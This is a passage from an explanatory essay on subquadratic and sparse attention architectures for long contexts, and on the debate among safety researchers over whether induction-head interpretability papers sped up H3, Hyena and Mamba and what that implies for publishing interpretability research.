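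Sun's other reason was that the software for linear attention was immature. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many linear layers spent more time moving data than calculating, and their state was more sensitive to rounding errors. They were also hard to combine with two techniques that make chatbots cheaper to run: reusing the stored state for the beginning of a conversation, and using a fast draft model to propose tokens for the main model to check.

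Sun expected engineers to solve these problems, and Moonshot AI soon solved some of them. It wrote software that lets models with Kimi Delta Attention reuse the stored beginnings of conversations, and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. It also limited how fast the layer can discard stored information. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the logarithm of the decay can't go below −5, so every component keeps at least 0.7% of its content at each step. This limit keeps the numbers within the range of a fast, low-precision format and lets the chip do all the computation as ordinary matrix multiplications.

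For M2, MiniMax also tried sliding windows, in which some layers attend only to recent tokens. It converted full-attention models to this design and trained them on hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the results.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Retrieving several items from 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
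| Retrieving several items from 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English from a language explained in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

To find out why, the team examined the models' attention patterns, including induction heads, for which it cites Olsson and colleagues. Sun reports that these long-distance patterns had formed early in pre-training and that later training could hardly change them. MiniMax could have kept full attention for the heads that needed it, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all. MiniMax thus used the induction-head research when it chose the architecture of a large commercial model, and the research helped explain why an alternative that needed less computation than full attention had failed.

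MiniMax's experience is weaker evidence about current hybrids than it may seem, because the company had tested Lightning Attention and sliding windows, not Gated DeltaNet. Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that many readers had wrongly concluded that efficient attention was dead. Sun had written that MiniMax was still working on it.

The Qwen Team later got the opposite result with a newer layer, Gated DeltaNet. It trained three models with 25 billion parameters each on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with sliding windows in the remaining layers of one model and Gated DeltaNet in those of the other. On average across nine benchmarks, the full-attention model scored 49.9, the sliding-window model 51.2 and the Gated DeltaNet model 53.8. The Gated DeltaNet model beat the full-attention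 model on eight of the nine.

This comparison is good evidence that Gated DeltaNet doesn't harm a model's general abilities and may improve them. But the nine benchmarks include MMLU, BBH and MATH, three of the four that had misled MiniMax, and none of the nine tests long-context retrieval, so the comparison doesn't settle whether hybrids do worse on harder tasks with long texts. The Qwen Team has used the design for several generations, including in models for long, multi-step tasks, which is stronger evidence that any such loss is tolerable.

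### How transformers reached long contexts without subquadratic layers

Transformers with attention in every layer also went from contexts of a few thousand tokens to a million, through several improvements that add up.

The first, FlashAttention, came from the people who went on to build H3. Tri Dao, Dan Fu and colleagues published it in May 2022, seven months before the H3 paper. A straightforward program for attention writes the scores for all pairs of tokens to the chip's main memory and reads them back to apply the softmax. FlashAttention never stores the full table. It goes through the keys in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far $m$, the sum of the weights $\ell$ and the weighted sum of the values $o$. When a block with scores $s_j$ arrives, it updates them as follows:

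$$m' = \max\big(m, \max_j s_j\big), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

The factor $e^{m-m'}$ corrects the earlier sums whenever a larger score turns up, so after the last block $o/\ell$ is exactly the result of ordinary attention. The arithmetic is still quadratic in the length of the text, but training memory grows only linearly, and the calculation runs several times faster. FlashAttention therefore weakened the case for replacing attention just as H3's developers were starting to work on a replacement.

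Models also needed to handle positions that they had never met in training. Most use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of components in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q\cdot R_{j-i}\,k$$

so the attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A model trained on 8,000 tokens has never seen the angles that occur at a distance of 60,000. Developers can divide all positions by eight, which brings a text of 64,000 tokens back into the familiar range, and then train the model a little longer. Refined methods such as YaRN slow down only the slower rotations, so that the model can still tell neighbouring tokens apart. MiniMax extended M2 in stages from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 192,000.

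Subquadratic layers may make this step easier. Kimi K3 has no position encoding because the fading memory of its linear layers already indicates the order of tokens. According to Neurohive, this is why it could reach a million tokens without any adjustment of RoPE. The Qwen Team also tried removing position encoding and saw little difference in pre-training, but after further training the model much more often failed to stop writing, so the team kept RoPE in the attention layers. A longer memory in the linear layers does not always help either. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) found that hybrids coped better with texts beyond their training length when the linear layers could use only a recent window.

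Sharing keys and values among heads reduces the cache. M2 has 48 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so its cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. Nemotron 3 Ultra shares each set among 32 heads. In the example of the 52-gigabyte cache, sharing each set among four heads would reduce the cache to 13 gigabytes, the same reduction as removing attention from three quarters of the layers. The two savings multiply, so a model with both would need about 3.3 gigabytes.

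Sliding windows save memory and computation. With a window of $w$ tokens, each layer compares a token with at most $w$ others, and information can travel up to $lw$ tokens through $l$ layers. MiniMax rejected this approach, but many other developers alternate sliding-window layers with full attention. Google does so in its open Gemma 3 models, and OpenAI does so in gpt-oss.

The most effective recent method is sparse attention, in which a model first estimates which earlier tokens matter and then attends only to those. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that accept a million tokens and have no recurrent or state-space layers. Both use two kinds of attention layer. The first kind merges the keys and values of small groups of tokens into single entries, scores these entries with an "indexer" that takes little compute, and attends only to the highest-scoring ones. The second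 compresses the text much more strongly and attends to all the resulting entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers of the first kind in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each of which selects 512 entries per token, and 20 of the second, which compress every 128 tokens into one entry and so reduce a million tokens to about 7,800 entries.

At a million tokens of context, the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so these savings add to earlier ones. MiniMax also adopted sparse attention for M3, the successor to its M2 series. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test model with 109 billion parameters, the method gave about the same quality as full attention with 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens.

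Sparse attention keeps earlier keys and values in the cache (though DeepSeek compresses them), so induction heads can still retrieve an earlier token if the indexer selects it. This is its main advantage over a fixed-size state. The indexer usually still has to score the whole text for each new token, so total computation remains quadratic, but with a much smaller constant factor. Developers can also add sparse attention to a model already trained with full attention. The Qwen Team first trained an indexer to imitate an existing model's full attention, which took 1,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens, and then switched the model to sparse attention.

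These methods limit how much the subquadratic layers can have contributed. If H3, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet had all arrived a year later, developers could still have offered million-token contexts in 2026, because DeepSeek did so without them. Some companies would have paid more to process long texts, and some of them would probably have turned to sparse attention sooner.

Developers have begun to combine linear and sparse attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes a similar combination in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026. Moonshot AI kept all 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and replaced the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. It would have had little reason to keep the linear layers if sparse attention alone were enough, so they presumably still offer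 worthwhile savings.

### What nobody outside the closed laboratories knows

Moonshot AI writes that Kimi K3 trails the strongest closed models in its comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the layer design of their flagship models, and Google reveals little about its own. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 called the model "Transformer-style" and withheld further details of the architecture. Google has described several Gemini models as transformers with expert layers. Models described in these ways could still contain subquadratic layers, since NVIDIA calls its Nemotron models "Mamba-Transformer" hybrids.

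The open models from the same companies are weak evidence about their closed ones. gpt-oss and Gemma 3 have attention in every layer, with sliding windows in some. This suggests that OpenAI and Google had not made linear layers their standard in 2025, but a company may leave its best ideas out of a model that competitors can download. Long context windows and low prices don't show which architecture a model uses, because hybrids and sparse attention can both produce them.

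If the closed models contain only attention, subquadratic layers have so far mainly helped developers somewhat behind the frontier by making their models cheaper to run, which may have increased the competitive pressure on the leaders. If the closed models are hybrids, the layers could have had a much larger effect, since a company that needs less computation for each long text can run longer tasks and do more reinforcement learning with the same chips. Even then, it would be unclear how much credit H3 and Mamba deserve, because a large laboratory could have developed its own version from linear attention or from unpublished research. Anthropic's staff knew about induction heads before anyone outside the company did, and could have used the idea in designing its models without leaving any public trace.

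## How interpretability and safety researchers have judged the size of the effect

Since 2023, interpretability and AI safety researchers have argued about how much the induction-head papers contributed to H3, Hyena and Mamba. Most of the debate took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing risks from AI. The main participants argued about whether the speed-up was large enough to worry about, but didn't estimate it in months. One of the sceptics later partly changed his mind.

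### The debate over H3 and Hyena

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presents H3 as the first real example of a capabilities externality, an unintended gain in AI capability from safety research. Until then, the worry about such gains had been mostly theoretical. But the post predicts that H3 and Hyena "will probably not shorten AI timelines much", meaning that they would hardly bring forward the arrival of very powerful AI, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The case mattered mainly because it showed that understanding a system can help people make it more capable.

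The prediction has held up for H3 and Hyena, which never became standard. It looks less accurate for the broader type of architecture, since about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are now linear.

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was more sceptical in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept its advantage at larger scale. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat designs with built-in human insight. When someone asked which built-in structures had lasted besides attention, the reply listed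 residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalisation. There is now a good case for adding short convolutions to that list.

Chan also saw a weakness in arguing from this track record. If very few advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. Suppose that one in fifty architectures inspired by interpretability lasts. There would then be about an 82% chance of ten failures in a row, so seeing them would hardly show that the risk is negligible. If the one that lasted brought AI progress forward by a year, the average effect would be about a week for each of the fifty. Chan therefore thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's opinion much in either direction.

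Another participant considered interpretability harmful on balance, arguing that new insights will mostly go into capabilities because these are easier to improve than safety and more people work on them. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, since a goal can be easy because many routes lead to it, in which case finding another may not help at all. The history of H3 partly supports this reply. By the end of 2022, developers could also have used Gated State Spaces with a few attention layers, the Delta Network or RWKV, although none of these did everything H3 did.

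In a separate forum thread, a participant who thought the worry exaggerated put the externalities of transparency research (roughly, interpretability) at "pretty much zero" and asked for one substantial advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone else answered that Hyena was "the probably-canonical example", because the Hyena paper cites Anthropic's induction-head work and the method might allow much longer contexts if it worked as well as claimed. But a citation doesn't show decisive influence, and language models have since reached much longer contexts mostly without Hyena.

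### Chan's change of mind after Mamba

In his notes on the Mamba paper, published in March 2024, Chan recalled that he and Neel Nanda used to argue that advances like these were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. That argument now felt "substantially weaker" to him. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities.

The change seems to have come more from Mamba's performance than from any new evidence of influence. In Chan's summary, Mamba used training computation as efficiently as modern transformers and needed much less computation to generate text. H3 had needed attention layers to keep up with transformers, so in 2023 a sceptic could still dismiss it as another alternative that would fail at scale.

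Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved a large Shapley share of the credit. He pointed out that researchers had studied how models perform toy tasks long before Anthropic did, and that Mamba's developers hadn't used Olsson and colleagues' repeated random tokens or their measure of induction. He said he wasn't very sure about this and didn't know whether Mamba was a big deal.

These opinions are compatible, because an advance can be important even if interpretability contributed little to it. How little depends heavily on whether something else could have taken its place. Suppose that a model like Mamba needs an efficient memory, a fast algorithm and a reason to worry about recall, and that having all of them brings it forward by 12 months. If only the induction-head papers could supply the reason, their Shapley share would be a third of the gain, or 4 months. Now suppose that ordinary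 error analysis could have supplied it too, for example because someone noticed that these models get repeated names wrong. The papers then add something only if the memory and the algorithm are already there and the error analysis is not. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so their share is

$$\phi = \frac{2}{24}\times 12 = 1 \text{ month}$$

The plain counterfactual impact falls even further, from 12 months to zero.

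Chan's point about toy tasks amounts to saying that a substitute existed. He is clearly right about the tests themselves, since associative recall was almost ten years old when Mamba appeared. His argument is weaker if the papers mainly contributed a reason to use such tests on language models, because the age of the tests doesn't explain why anyone would use them that way. His observation about the repeated random tokens mainly shows that Mamba's developers worked from H3's version of the test, and doesn't show that Anthropic had little influence on H3.

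One commenter replied to Chan that his claim was handwavy. The commenter thought state-space models could well have reached the same stage without mechanistic interpretability, and that "being inspired by" something "is not a quantitative claim". That criticism is fair, but it also applies to the commenter's own view, because being able to imagine the same progress without Anthropic's papers doesn't show how long it would have taken. The commenter also thought that shallower kinds of interpretability had helped capabilities more directly, especially by making trained models run faster. One example was attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text. Software that keeps those tokens in the cache can discard many later ones with little harm.

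Another reply below Chan's notes cited StripedHyena, Griffin and Based as signs that recurrent layers might work well with even a tiny window of ordinary attention. A window would give these layers several chances to store and retrieve a piece of information, whereas a purely recurrent model has to capture it when it appears. The recurrent layers in such a hybrid might then not have to match Mamba's, which would make Mamba's success without attention less important. H3's results had already suggested this, since its advantage over Gated State Spaces nearly vanished once both models had some attention. Later large models did keep some attention, though usually over the whole text and not just a small window. If improvements to the recurrent layer matter less in hybrids, so does any help interpretability gave in finding them.

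A later forum post, *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, defends something close to Chan and Nanda's original position. It argues that Mamba and RWKV perform comparably to attention in small and medium-sized models but seem to do worse on benchmarks at frontier scale. Its main evidence is that its author knows of no frontier model that uses them, apart from hybrids of Mamba and attention. This is weak evidence about closed models, because their developers mostly keep their architectures secret. Excluding hybrids also leaves out the most important cases, since large models use these layers almost only in hybrids. The post's argument does count against the idea that Mamba made attention unnecessary, which would have been a much larger externality than reducing the compute needed for long texts.

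### Direct and diffuse influence

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024) makes a broader charge, comparing interpretability research to the space race. At the peak of the race, the United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on space, and landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex suggests that interpretability may have come to dominate safety research for a similar reason, because AI companies can use it to find inefficiencies in their models.

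*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* gives only one specific example of a capability gain, Hyena. It quotes Hyena's developers suggesting that designs "informed by" simple principles and interpretability benchmarks may form the basis for efficient large models. It also introduces them as the team that "broke the quadratic attention bottleneck", which overstates what Hyena achieved in language modelling. The example does little to support the analogy, because H3's and Hyena's developers were mostly academics using published research, and their work doesn't show that companies fund interpretability for its commercial value.

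In the discussion below *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, one commenter wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability "to make any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". The commenter added that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good, but had not looked closely at Hyena and relied on a general expectation that most papers on subquadratic attention disappoint. That expectation is a sensible starting point, since most proposed replacements for attention have failed, but it isn't an assessment of this case.

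Another participant offered to bet against this. They argued that Chris Olah, who co-wrote both induction-head papers, had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning, and that this had probably improved many decisions about capabilities, even if nobody could point to one. They compared his work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the field's best researchers like, which has surely helped machine learning even though it would be hard to name a result that depended on it. The sceptic replied that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, but couldn't say much about the details.

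This kind of influence would leave few traces in citations, and no ablation could measure it. Fu and colleagues' remark that work on the mechanisms inside transformers "informed the design" of H3 is about as much evidence as one could expect. But if Anthropic's work had quickly changed how the whole field thought about architectures, other groups should also have started designing for recall soon after March 2022. Gated State Spaces and Mega, both from mid-2022, instead give speed and a preference for nearby tokens as the reasons for their designs. So the influence seems to have started in one lab and spread to others through H3, at least in its first year.

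Potts (2025) makes the boldest claim about the case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models" and naming Based and H3. This is one of several examples he uses to rebut the view that interpretability has produced no major innovations. He wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, and wanted fewer sceptical reactions to the field and more talented colleagues in it. He counts better state-space models as a success, while forum writers discuss them as a possible harm.

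Potts's claim is easiest to defend for Based, because its developers used a recall test that they traced to the induction-head papers. H3 was also better than earlier state-space models. But "led to" doesn't imply that these models would otherwise have come much later, and he gives no estimate of the delay.

He also defines interpretability very broadly. He argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that even informal analysis of this kind counts as interpretability. By that standard, a researcher who compares the mistakes of Hyena and a transformer is doing interpretability, and almost any route to better recall would count as a success for the field. Such a success provides little evidence of what would have happened without Anthropic's two papers.

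Potts also disagrees with Chan's 2023 comment about the Bitter Lesson. He writes that a proposal from interpretability doesn't have to build in specialised human knowledge. His example is position encodings, where studying the weaknesses of older methods led to ones that scaled better and helped make long contexts possible. Short convolutions fit his description, since they contain no knowledge about language and have stayed useful in very large models. But they are a poor example of interpretability's influence, because Primer and RWKV used them first.

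### Who had direct knowledge, and who had a stake

Most of these judgements rest on the same few sentences in the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, so they are far from independent. The developers know best how they arrived at their designs, but only the published account by Poli and colleagues mentions interpretability, while Hazy Research's does not. The forum writers argue from such published statements and don't report asking the developers what they would have done without the induction-head papers.

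Researchers inside AI companies may know more, but they have reasons to keep quiet. In one comment, Olah explained that Anthropic decides case by case what to release, "weighing expected safety benefit against capabilities/acceleratory risk", and formally reviews difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to publish, because he didn't think that would be responsible, and he gave no estimate for induction heads.

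Several participants also had a stake in the answer. Nanda had co-written the papers, and a small effect would make them easier to defend as safety research. plex thought interpretability received far too much of the field's effort, and a large effect would support that view. Potts wanted to show that his field produces useful results. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to Chan's 2024 notes than to the other judgements. In the notes, Chan weakened his own public argument and separated how well Mamba works from how much interpretability had contributed to it.

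## What the case implies for publishing interpretability research

Laboratories have to decide whether to publish a finding before anyone knows who will use it. H3 made this decision urgent for interpretability researchers. Chan recalled in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that safety researchers on Twitter worried that interpretability had produced a capability advance. This led him and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, to write in 2023 about when such work should stay private. They also asked several colleagues, whose opinions differed widely.

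Hobbhahn and Chan write that two recent capability papers, presumably those on H3 and Hyena, cited the induction-head work as a core motivation, and that their authors had confirmed this. The work therefore probably did influence the designs, but this doesn't show how long they would have taken without it.

### Open publication or a gradual release

Hobbhahn and Chan start from the benefits of publishing. Solving the safety problem probably takes many people who build on each other's work, and outsiders can't join in if they can't read it. Researchers also take more care over work that others will check, and they need publications for their careers.

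Against this, they describe three ways interpretability can help capabilities. It can directly produce a better model, motivate someone else's design, or help developers find out more quickly why a model fails. They put the induction-head work in the second group and knew of no examples in the first. They also expect interpretability to become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same rate, so the small number of capability gains so far may only mean that the field is immature.

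Hobbhahn and Chan propose releasing work gradually, according to its risk. Researchers would first show a risky finding to a few trusted people and organisations. Less risky work could go on a safety forum, then on a preprint server, and finally to a large conference, where most readers care more about capabilities than about safety. They consider basic insights into how networks work the most dangerous, because these can change how people design or train models. They see less danger in methods that only detect whether a model represents some concept, and very little in another example of a known kind of circuit.

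They recommend caution mainly because a few publications account for most of the impact, good or bad, and nobody can take back a paper once it is online. A researcher who has safely published five minor results has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

The proposal depends on recognising a major result early, which would have been difficult here. A reviewer could easily have considered Elhage and colleagues' paper on toy models harmless. Olsson and colleagues' later claim about in-context learning made the circuit interesting to people who build large models.

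One participant in the discussion argued for publishing anyway. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a paper available to both fields should help interpretability more in relative terms. Suppose interpretability has 100 researchers and capabilities has 10,000, and a paper saves each field ten person-years of work. Interpretability then gains a tenth of a year and capabilities a thousandth. But a larger field also has more people who might find a use for the paper. If the work saved grows in proportion to the number of researchers, interpretability loses this advantage.

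Nanda, a co-author of both papers, wants a large, open field with many academics. He accepts that "do no harm" is too high a standard for such a field. He worries about direct effects on capabilities and gives induction heads as his example. But he thinks researchers can't usefully predict indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, and that trying to would paralyse them. He thinks choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish, because work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. He also wants the field to reward true explanations of models rather than improvements in their scores.

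This view is difficult to apply because researchers choose a project before they know the result. Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. The induction-head papers would have passed this test easily because they added a great deal of understanding, but that understanding is also what H3's developers most clearly used. The test can therefore rule out a paper that only helps capabilities, but not one that also improves understanding.

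James Payor, another participant, reached the opposite conclusion about the same papers. He called the transformer-circuits work great and was glad to have read it, but expected that it had been "pretty harmful to publish". In his view, improving models is easier than understanding them, and far more people have reasons to try to improve them, so attention from the wider field mostly speeds up capabilities. He gave Hyena as an example. He would rather attract researchers through workshops, where the organisers can choose whom to invite.

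Nanda replied that excellent work like this draws many researchers into interpretability, which could be a huge benefit if they produce useful safety research. Payor conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. His example has since become weaker, because Hyena has had little influence on large language models.

### Sharing within a closed group

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He argues that if the field ever understands AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, it will probably find serious capability improvements along the way, so it should start working privately before then. He would like researchers from different organisations to share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use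 them to advance capabilities.

In 2023 Soares guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth. He also thinks it is much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. His argument is mainly about future publications, and it doesn't imply that Anthropic should have withheld the induction-head papers.

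A closed group would be hard to run. Its members would have to trust people at competing companies, and some members would eventually change jobs. Academics couldn't easily join, because they need to publish. When someone asked Payor how private sharing could work beyond a single organisation, he had no better answer than to keep findings within one research group, though he suggested a website where authors choose their readers. Another writer imagined a laboratory that shares its interpretability research only with a few leading AI companies. These companies could use the research to improve safety the most, but they could also use it to make their models more capable, whatever their intentions.

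Secrecy may also slow interpretability research itself. One participant compared interpretability software to early cars, which their users improved through thousands of small changes. This participant would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if, by then, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. The argument is convincing for tools but applies less well to the induction-head papers, whose main contribution was an idea that a small group could have discussed in private.

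### Why interpretability in particular?

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, asked whether interpretability deserved this much scrutiny. He argued that any basic research into how machine learning works might help make AI more capable, and that other safety research had already had much larger effects. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was by then changing the world through chatbots. He added that making a network more interpretable usually makes it perform worse, in which case publishing the method carries little risk and may be especially worthwhile.

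His comparison is fair, because FlashAttention had nothing to do with interpretability and did more than H3 to make long contexts practical. But interpretability researchers control only what they publish themselves, and the risk from their papers isn't reduced because other research poses a larger one. The induction-head work is also an exception to the usual pattern of interpretable models performing worse, since smeared keys improved small transformers.

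Casper thinks it is often better not to do research that is too risky to publish, because secrets leak and others copy them. This rule would prevent some of the private research that Soares wants to protect. If Soares is right that safety requires a deep understanding of AI systems, avoiding the dangerous parts of that research would also prevent a solution.

### How Anthropic says it decides

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared on 8 March 2023, a day after Hyena's developers published their blog post. It divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models generally better, including by making language models more efficient. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods for training models to behave well. "Alignment science", which includes mechanistic interpretability,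 examines whether models actually behave well and why.

Anthropic was already concerned about acceleration when the second induction-head paper came out. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. But the three categories are based on the purpose of the research, and readers may use it for other purposes. The smeared-key experiment was alignment science by this standard, but it also showed how a small architectural change improves a model, which capabilities researchers want to know.

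A reader raised this problem with Anthropic, using Hyena as an example, and asked whether the company should keep more interpretability research private. Olah replied that the company decides case by case and doesn't treat any research area as automatically safe to publish. He wrote that difficult cases go through an infohazard review, which considers the harm that information could do if it spread. He didn't say in his reply whether this procedure existed in 2021 and 2022, or whether the induction-head papers went through it.

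Outsiders can't check how well the procedure works. One contributor to a March 2023 forum thread, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, remarked that Anthropic's policy seemed less public than parts of the policy at Conjecture, another AI safety company. Anthropic has a plausible reason to withhold details, because a list of topics it considers dangerous would show others where to look. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether a decision was careful or commercially convenient.

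This doubt came up again in September 2024, when a forum user counted only about five safety papers from Anthropic so far that year, despite its large safety team, and suggested that the company might be holding back research that gave it a competitive advantage. Someone else had heard a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to judge work that was probably fine to publish. This is hearsay, but reviewing everything case by case does mean that harmless papers also have to wait.

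More recent documents deal more with Anthropic's models than with its papers. In its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises to assess Claude's behaviour regularly, drawing on its interpretability research, and to publish the results in system cards or Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a framework for assessing frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. These assessments cover what a model might do, not whether a paper about its inner workings would help other developers. Olah's short reply appears to be the company's most specific public answer to that second question.

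### What safety research gained from the papers

Anthropic could have used its knowledge of induction heads without publishing it, so the safety benefit of publishing consists of what other people did with the papers.

The clearest benefit of publishing was that outside researchers could check the work. They replicated some of the results and later cast doubt on the broadest claim. Safety researchers who rely on an explanation of in-context learning need to know about those doubts. Researchers also tested new methods on induction heads, including causal scrubbing, which checks whether a proposed explanation accounts for a network's behaviour. A well-understood circuit is useful for this because people can tell when a method gives a wrong answer.

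Public discussion also improved the first paper's account of small models. An outside researcher constructed an example in which several simple rules compete for one attention head's attention and thereby produce more complicated behaviour. Olah answered that he had known that such rules compete but hadn't realised that this could happen. In another exchange, he acknowledged that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the induction heads in their two-layer models because of a bug in software he had written. (He doesn't say who found it, so this correction might also have happened without publication.)

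There is less evidence that the papers led to methods for making models safer. In the 2023 discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant said activation addition, which steers a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, was the only new safety method they knew of that had come from interpretability. Others mentioned a similar method that came from research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. The same participant thought that every paper using interpretability to advance capabilities relied on Anthropic's transformer-circuits work. If so, these safety methods came from a different line of research than the one that helped capabilities most.

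The participant concluded that interpretability should focus on questions specific to safety, especially what a model values and how training influences those values. Such findings would be less useful to someone who only wants a better model. Another commenter objected to judging exploratory research by whether it quickly produces a method for one problem, since it aims at a general understanding of models. Both points have some merit. General understanding may well be necessary for safety, but its benefits come later and are harder to attribute than those of a new architecture.

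As Nanda argued, the papers' largest benefit may be that they drew people into the field. Nobody has measured how many people they drew in or how many would have come anyway, so this benefit is about as hard to estimate as the papers' effect on architectures.

### A decision with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows which of these uncertainties matter most. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a laboratory has made an interpretability discovery and is deciding whether to publish it. The expected cost is

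$$\text{cost} = p \times m \times s$$

where $p$ is the chance that architecture researchers use the discovery, $m$ is the number of months by which it brings their design forward, and $s$ is the share of frontier AI progress that depends on this design. If $p = 0.2$, $m = 10$ and $s = 0.05$, publication brings frontier AI forward by 0.1 months on average, or three days.

The laboratory can estimate the safety benefit in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that safety researchers build on the discovery and that, if they do, it saves four months in a tenth of all safety research. Publication then advances safety research as a whole by an expected $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ months, or six days.

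The two figures are comparable because safety researchers lose a day of preparation if powerful AI arrives a day sooner. On this basis, publishing gives them a net gain of three days. But the last days before powerful AI arrives may be worth more than earlier ones, since there will be more researchers and more advanced models to study. If each lost day counts double, the three days lost cancel out the six gained.

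The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The last column gives the result if the discovery is shared only with a trusted group, assuming this preserves a third of the safety benefit and does a tenth of the harm. All figures are in days.

| Situation | Cost of open publication | Safety benefit of open publication | Net benefit, open | Net benefit, trusted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
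| Nothing else would have led to the design | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 80% chance that another route leads to the design just as soon | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 80% chance that someone else publishes the same discovery just as soon | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| As in the first row, plus a 1% chance of a very large effect | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse, so a laboratory that says "someone would have done it anyway" should specify which it means. In the second, architecture researchers could have reached the same design through their own error analysis or an older test. Publishing then does little harm, and safety researchers still get something they wouldn't otherwise have had. In the third, another group would have published the discovery itself, so the laboratory's choice to publish or withhold it makes little difference to either the harm or the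 benefit.

The induction-head papers fit the second row best, because parts of these designs could also have come from Primer, RWKV and the older recall tests. But if every laboratory assumes that the others' work could replace its own, a Shapley value is a better guide than a plain counterfactual.

The last row represents Hobbhahn and Chan's concern about rare, very large effects by adding a 1% chance that the discovery brings half of all frontier progress forward by 20 months. This increases the expected acceleration by $0.01 \times 20 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ months, or about three days. Open publication then has no net benefit, and showing the discovery to a trusted group is better. A difference of about one percentage point in this probability could explain most of the disagreement between Nanda and the more cautious researchers, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability that precisely.

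### Three tempting conclusions

If the induction-head papers sped up new architectures by only a few months, that was partly because other researchers already had the components. A discovery without such substitutes could have a much larger effect, so this case doesn't show that interpretability research is safe to publish in general. Potts argues that studies of attention, including attention sinks and unusually large internal values, have already led to many fundamental improvements. He defines interpretability broadly, so his examples aren't a fair measure of what papers like Anthropic's usually do, but they do show that knowing how a model works can help people improve it.

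The effect may also grow as the field matures. One safety researcher thought interpretability had been harmless mainly because it had explained so little. The researcher expected large capability gains if people could understand a game-playing network's algorithm well enough to rewrite it by hand, and thought safety required about that much understanding. If so, the field's early record is a poor guide to the effects of later work.

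Condemning publication because it inspired one architecture would be equally wrong. H3 is well known among safety researchers because its developers credited interpretability, but nobody keeps a list of the interpretability papers that had no effect on capabilities. A ban on publication would also have prevented outsiders from correcting Anthropic's claims.

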